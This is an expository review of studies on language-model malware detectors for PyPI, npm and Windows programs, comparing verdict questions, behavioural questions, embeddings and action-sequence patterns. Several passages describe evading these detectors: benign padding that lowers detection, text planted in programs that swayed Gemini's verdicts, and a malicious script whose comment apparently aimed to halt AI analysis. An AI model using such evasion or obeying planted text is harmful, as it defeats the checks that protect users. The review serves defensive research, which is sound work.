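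Models are worse at identifying exactly what makes a program malicious than at judging whether it is malicious. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on packages from PyPI. Mean F1 scores for judging whether a package was malicious ranged from 0.40 to 0.99 across models. The score was 0.69 for naming which of seven types of malicious behaviour a package showed, and 0.48 for naming which of 47 specific indicators it contained. The models recognised indicators that look like familiar code patterns, but missed those that depend on context or the author's purpose.

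One would expect this from models that partly follow wording, although a model might also understand a behaviour and label it wrongly. The verdict scores are imprecise because each model was tested in each setting on only 103 files, ten of them malicious. In *Is "Knowing It's Malicious Enough?"*, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap with seven models, which recovered meaningful behaviours but struggled to judge which were decisive. Most of the models in Ryan and colleagues' test were small, and the only commercial one, GPT-4.1, dates from April 2025, so current models may do better.

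### One question or thirty-two

Basciano, Farina and Monteleone (2026), in *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection*, compared several ways of getting a verdict from the same model. A decision model reads a text and a question with a fixed set of answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing anything. Their main model, CLM-8B, uses the language model Qwen3-8B to turn the text and question into a list of numbers u, and each possible answer a into another list vₐ. The probability of an answer is

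P(a) = exp(λ × cos(u, vₐ)) / Σ exp(λ × cos(u, vₐ′))

where cos measures how closely two lists point in the same direction, the sum covers all possible answers a′, and λ controls how strongly the model favours the closest one.

The researchers first turned each Windows program into text. A decompiler reconstructed approximate source code from the machine code, and another tool checked the program against rules that identify capabilities, such as injecting code into another process. The resulting description covered the file's sections, imports, capabilities and strings, along with up to 16 reconstructed functions. It was limited to 7,680 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model reads. The researchers never ran any of the programs.

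They also looked for shortcuts in the data. The year of compilation alone separated malicious from benign files with an AUC of 0.83, and the names of the compiler and related tools reached 0.78–0.80. The descriptions therefore left out timestamps, tool names and file names, and used neutral labels for libraries that are not part of Windows. The researchers also kept only one file from each group with identical executable sections, which removed 79.8% of the BODMAS malware.

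A model could still learn the shortcut of associating longer descriptions with benign software. In a trial run, descriptions of benign programs averaged 6,229 tokens, compared with 4,385 for malware.

Basciano and colleagues built four detectors on CLM-8B:

- The first asks a single question, whether the program is malware.
- The second asks 32 questions, about 28 malicious behaviours and four signs of benign software, and combines the answers with decision trees.
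- The third trains a small network on the embedding, which is the model's internal list of numbers for the description and the verdict question.
- The fourth, S1Mal, gives decision trees both the 32 answers and the score from the embedding.

They trained on malware first seen up to October 2019 and tested on 4,703 malicious files from January to September 2020, along with 6,126 benign files. They set each threshold to allow 1% false positives on separate validation files. The last row of the table is for a simple model that uses facts from a shorter description, without a language model.

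| Detector | AUROC | Malware caught | Benign files flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single verdict question | 0.719 | 8.8% | 1.2% |
| 32 behavioural questions | 0.976 | 57.9% | 1.2% |
| Embedding | 0.994 | 90.9% | 1.1% |
| S1Mal (answers and embedding) | 0.995 | 93.5% | 1.5% |
| Facts without a language model | 0.990 | 88.2% | 1.9% |

The single question worked poorly with all 13 language models tested, giving AUROCs from 0.40 to 0.86. Asking about behaviours and training a model to combine the answers raised all 13 AUROCs to between 0.91 and 0.98. This might suggest that the language models detect harmful behaviour but weigh it poorly.

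The researchers also tried a rule that needs no training. If p_q is the probability that the program shows malicious behaviour q, the rule calculates

S = 1 − Π(1 − p_q)

which is high if any of the 28 behaviours seems likely, and then reduces the score if the program shows signs of being benign. For all 13 models, this rule did worse than a trained combination of the same answers. Legitimate programs do many of the same things, so training may help by finding the combinations that matter. But it can also find answers that merely happen to differ between the two collections.

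The embedding detector raises the same doubt. Using the sections, imports, capabilities or strings alone, instead of the whole shorter description, lowered its AUROC by at most 0.017. The part about sections gives their names, sizes and randomness, but almost no information about what the program does, so the detector does not need behavioural evidence to separate these files. Basciano and colleagues nevertheless conclude that it relies on such evidence, because its ranking of files barely changed when they removed the strings and section names.

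The language model's advantage also disappeared on malware from another source. On files from 2017, S1Mal caught 54.8% of the malware, the behavioural questions 22.2%, and the simple model without a language model 66.5%, though the simple model also had the highest false positive rate. All the malware was older than CLM-8B, which could have been trained on reports about it.

### Behavioural answers from static text

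The 32 questions ask what a program does, but the answers record whether certain items appear in a text description, so they are not execution-tied features. For process injection, for example, the model should answer "true" if the description contains the relevant function names or capabilities.

The model cannot tell the toy script from its harmless version by a list of the calls `read_secret`, `connect` and `send` alone. Reconstructed code could show which value reaches `send`, but only if the relevant function is among the 16 in the description and packing has not hidden it. Even then, the program might never run that function.

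CLM-8B reads the descriptions fairly accurately. When asked about imports, strings and capabilities that were present, it confirmed 94.5% of them. It never affirmed an absent capability, but it did affirm 17.2% of randomly chosen absent import names. Basciano and colleagues suggest adding sandbox results in future work to cover behaviour that static analysis misses.

### Padding the description

The researchers then added benign import lines and strings to the descriptions, equal to 5% to 25% of the text. The table shows the share detected among 111 malicious files for which the model could answer at every level of padding.

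| Detector | No padding | 5% padding | 25% padding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 behavioural questions | 78.38% | 63.06% | 41.44% |
| Embedding | 88.29% | 63.96% | 50.45% |
| S1Mal | 90.99% | 85.59% | 63.06% |

Padding of 25% changed only 4.05% of the behavioural answers and none of the answers to the single verdict question, but the trained detectors missed many more files than before. If they still missed every file they had missed without padding, the attack success rate was 47% for the behavioural questions, 43% for the embedding and 31% for S1Mal.

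Small changes in probability can cause this. Suppose a simple model adds up the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), of ten answers and flags a program if the total is at least 21. If each probability is 0.90, the total is 22.0. If padding lowers each to 0.88, every answer is still "yes", but the total falls to 19.9 and the model no longer flags the program. An analyst who looked only at the ten answers would not see why the result changed.

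S1Mal held up better because padding affected its two sources of evidence on different files. With 5% padding, 83% of the malware was caught by at least one of the other two detectors, but only 44% was caught by both.

Nobody had optimised the padding against these detectors, so an adaptive attack could do more damage. The researchers also padded the descriptions rather than the programs. Each part of a real description has a size limit, so content added to a program might push out other evidence or be left out itself. The test excluded files whose padded descriptions were too long for the model.

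Benign and malicious descriptions differ in length, and padding lengthens the malicious ones, so length may explain part of the effect. The choice of content probably mattered too. In the test on malware from 2017, removing all strings raised the embedding detector's detection rate from 52.6% to 61.3% and its false positive rate from 1.2% to 2.6%, so strings mostly counted as evidence of benign software.

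The wording of the question had a large effect even when the description stayed the same. Paraphrasing the verdict question changed an average of 26.1% of CLM-8B's verdicts, and paraphrasing the behavioural questions changed 23.4% of the decisions based on them. An attacker cannot exploit this directly, because a defender can keep the wording fixed, but a model that responded only to the program's behaviour would not change so many verdicts.

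Text planted in a program to influence the model has also changed verdicts. In an experiment that Basciano and colleagues cite, it changed 30 of 35 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In August 2026, the security company ESET described a malicious script used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment apparently meant to make AI analysis stop before it reached the harmful code. ESET does not report whether the comment worked, but recommends further checks whenever a model refuses to answer or fails to finish.

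### The same model with different evidence

Source packages avoid some of these problems because a model can read the code itself. But the harmful part may be only a small fraction of a package's code. *MalTotal* (2026) found that language models worked best with short, relevant extracts, and that irrelevant content could lower their accuracy.

In *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared 11 tools (16 counting different versions) on npm, the main repository of JavaScript packages. The benchmark contained 6,420 malicious package versions and 7,288 popular benign packages. The table shows seven of the detectors. Precision is the share of flagged packages that are malicious.

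| Detector | Main evidence | Precision | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSSGadget | Text patterns | 50.4% | 91.6% |
| SAP, decision tree | Counts of tokens, file types and similar items | 99.9% | 65.6% |
| GENIE | Data flow under strict conditions | 99.8% | 46.1% |
| GuardDog | Code patterns and data flow | 97.0% | 89.9% |
| ProfMal | Behaviour graphs from code and execution | 97.6% | 77.5% |
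| SocketAI | Language model with the code alone | 98.2% | 44.4% |
| IntelGuard | Language model with similar known attacks | 98.2% | 93.8% |

SocketAI and IntelGuard both used GPT-4.1 mini, yet one caught more than twice as much malware as the other. SocketAI has the model write a report, challenge its conclusions and write a final report. IntelGuard divides a package into pieces and retrieves similar cases from a collection based on more than 8,000 reports of earlier attacks. The model then compares each piece with those cases.

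The researchers attribute the whole difference to how each system presents its evidence. This is plausible, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of the retrieved cases. SocketAI reads at most 20 files per package, so its model sometimes did not receive the harmful code. The researchers also had to rebuild SocketAI from its published description. IntelGuard's reports may cover some of the same attacks as the benchmark, since attackers often reuse identical code in many packages. If so, part of IntelGuard's success would come from recognising known malware.

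The results for conventional tools do not consistently favour execution-tied features. GuardDog follows data from sensitive sources to network calls, but more than 90% of its detections came from two of its 22 rules, one for misuse of installation scripts and one for suspicious web addresses. GENIE's query for stolen system information requires at least three kinds of data to flow to the same network call, so it misses simpler thefts. OSSGadget matches words even in comments and documentation, and flagged about 79% of the benign packages.

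SAP's decision tree caught 3.2% of packages that collected data without sending it away, but 79.3% of those that did both. The researchers argue that a chain of actions, such as reading the computer's name and then sending it over the network, is easier to detect than a single action. However, SAP's features do not record such chains, so the two groups of packages probably differed in other ways that its counts could pick up.

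The study also checked the malicious packages for evasion techniques, and experts found none in 80.3% of them. SAP's decision tree caught at most 26.6% of packages with obfuscated strings. ProfMal, despite its behaviour graphs, caught only 25.9% of the 81 packages that checked their environment and 11.9% of the 42 that resisted analysis in other ways, though these are small samples. IntelGuard caught at least 66.7% of the packages using each technique.

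These figures compare different packages, which may differ in more than the evasion technique. The researchers did not modify any packages or test padding, so the results do not show how a detector's verdict would change if someone added irrelevant code to a package it had caught.

Between 2021 and 2023, the share of malware that SAP's decision tree caught also fell from 87.2% to 39.5%, and ProfMal's share fell from 90.4% to 65.9%. The malware had become simpler, with the average number of sensitive calls falling from 12.5 to 6.8 per package, so there was less for either kind of feature to record. IntelGuard stayed above 91% from 2021 onwards. Guo and colleagues credit its use of earlier cases, but those cases could again include attacks from the same period.

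### Action sequences in Python packages

Another way to direct a language model towards behaviour is to have it translate code into a list of actions before any verdict is reached. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes PyGuard, a detector for Python packages that does this. PyGuard treats different ways of sending data over the network as the same action, as with merged graph nodes.

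The researchers ran four existing tools on 18,137 packages and collected the code the tools flagged, correctly or not. GPT-4.1 extracted the surrounding code and helped create a list of 327 actions, which human experts reviewed. This produced 2,431 sequences averaging 4.2 actions each. The model derived the sequences from source code, so they describe what the program might do and are not execution traces.

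An algorithm then searched the sequences for ordered subsequences and kept those that occurred only in malicious code or only in benign code, along with some that occurred much more often in one class than the other. Removing redundant patterns left 304, of which 86 occurred only in malicious code and 192 only in benign code.

PyGuard labels a file malicious if it matches any exclusively malicious pattern, even if it also matches a benign one. If the patterns it matches are all exclusively benign, PyGuard labels it benign. In other cases, GPT-4.1 decides by comparing the code with similar malicious and benign examples.

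On 4,757 test packages, PyGuard had an accuracy of 99.50%, with two false alarms and 19 missed malicious packages. Some of the missed packages imported or downloaded their harmful code from elsewhere, and the rest kept it in non-Python files. The test may have been easy, since copies of the same malware could appear in both the training and test data. On 2,098 newer packages, accuracy was 97.37%.

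The main robustness test used an obfuscation tool that renames variables, encodes strings and rearranges control flow. Montaruli and colleagues had trained their Python detector on packages rewritten in similar ways, whereas PyGuard relies on action sequences staying the same after obfuscation. The table compares PyGuard with GPT-4.1 on its own and with a smaller model that used the same patterns. The last two columns give results for 1,019 benign and 1,050 malicious obfuscated packages.

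| Detector | Accuracy, ordinary packages | Accuracy, obfuscated packages | False alarms | Missed malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 alone | 96.72% | 68.58% | 637 | 13 |
| GPT-4.1 mini with patterns | 99.51% | 97.65% | 36 | 12 |
| PyGuard (GPT-4.1 with patterns) | 99.50% | 98.28% | 25 | 10 |

GPT-4.1 alone still caught almost all the malware after obfuscation, but it also flagged more than 60% of the benign packages. Obfuscation had not changed what these packages did, so the model was evidently treating obscure wording as a sign of malice. The patterns removed most of these false alarms, even with the smaller model. This is strong evidence that the same model can depend much less on wording when it has to identify actions and compare them with known cases.

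Padding is different from obfuscation, however. The researchers argue that inserting benign steps would not help an attacker because, as in the toy trace, the actions in a pattern need not be next to each other. Malicious patterns also override benign ones, so benign steps cannot outweigh a match.

But the argument holds only if the language model still extracts the malicious actions correctly from a longer file. In a check of 500 pieces of code, it extracted the full sequence correctly for 92.2%, and most of its errors were actions that were not in the code. The argument also does not cover malware that matches no exclusively malicious pattern. Those patterns missed about a quarter of the malicious test packages, and added benign code could affect how the later stage handles these packages. Guo and colleagues did not test inserted steps.

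### Predicted execution traces

A code world model predicts what code will do when it runs. If its predictions were reliable, a detector could get something like an execution trace without running the program. *The Double Life of Code World Models* (Sahoo, 2025) tests this idea as a way to find hidden malicious behaviour in code written by AI.

The method creates several versions of a program by renaming variables, changing the layout or adding code that never runs, none of which should affect behaviour. A language model then predicts the variables' values at each step and the final output for every version. If the predictions disagree too much, the method rejects the program. Padding is therefore part of the test, because a reliable prediction should not depend on it.

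In the experiments, the method rejected 81.7–86.7% of malicious programs, but also 97.5–100% of benign ones. Rejecting programs at random at the same overall rate would have separated the two classes better. Sahoo attributes the false alarms partly to inconsistent predictions for versions of a program that do the same thing. Random variation in the model's output may explain some of this inconsistency, but the wording of the code may also have influenced the predictions.

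The study names several simpler methods for comparison, including text patterns and entropy, a measure of how random a program's characters look. The results section gives no scores for them, so the study does not show whether predicted traces work better than token statistics.

Sahoo also gives a theoretical estimate of how hard it would be to evade the method. With k versions of a program, the attacker's expected cost grows in proportion to

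(M/N)^(k − 1)

where M is the number of possible programs and N the number of possible traces. If M is much larger than N, each extra version makes evasion far more expensive. But the estimate assumes that the model predicts every trace perfectly and that programs are spread evenly across the possible traces. Neither is true in practice, so the result does not show that the tested detector is secure.

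Sahoo proposes using predictions as a first check and running suspicious programs in a sandbox. At the reported error rates, almost every benign program would go to the sandbox, while 13–18% of the malicious ones would not.
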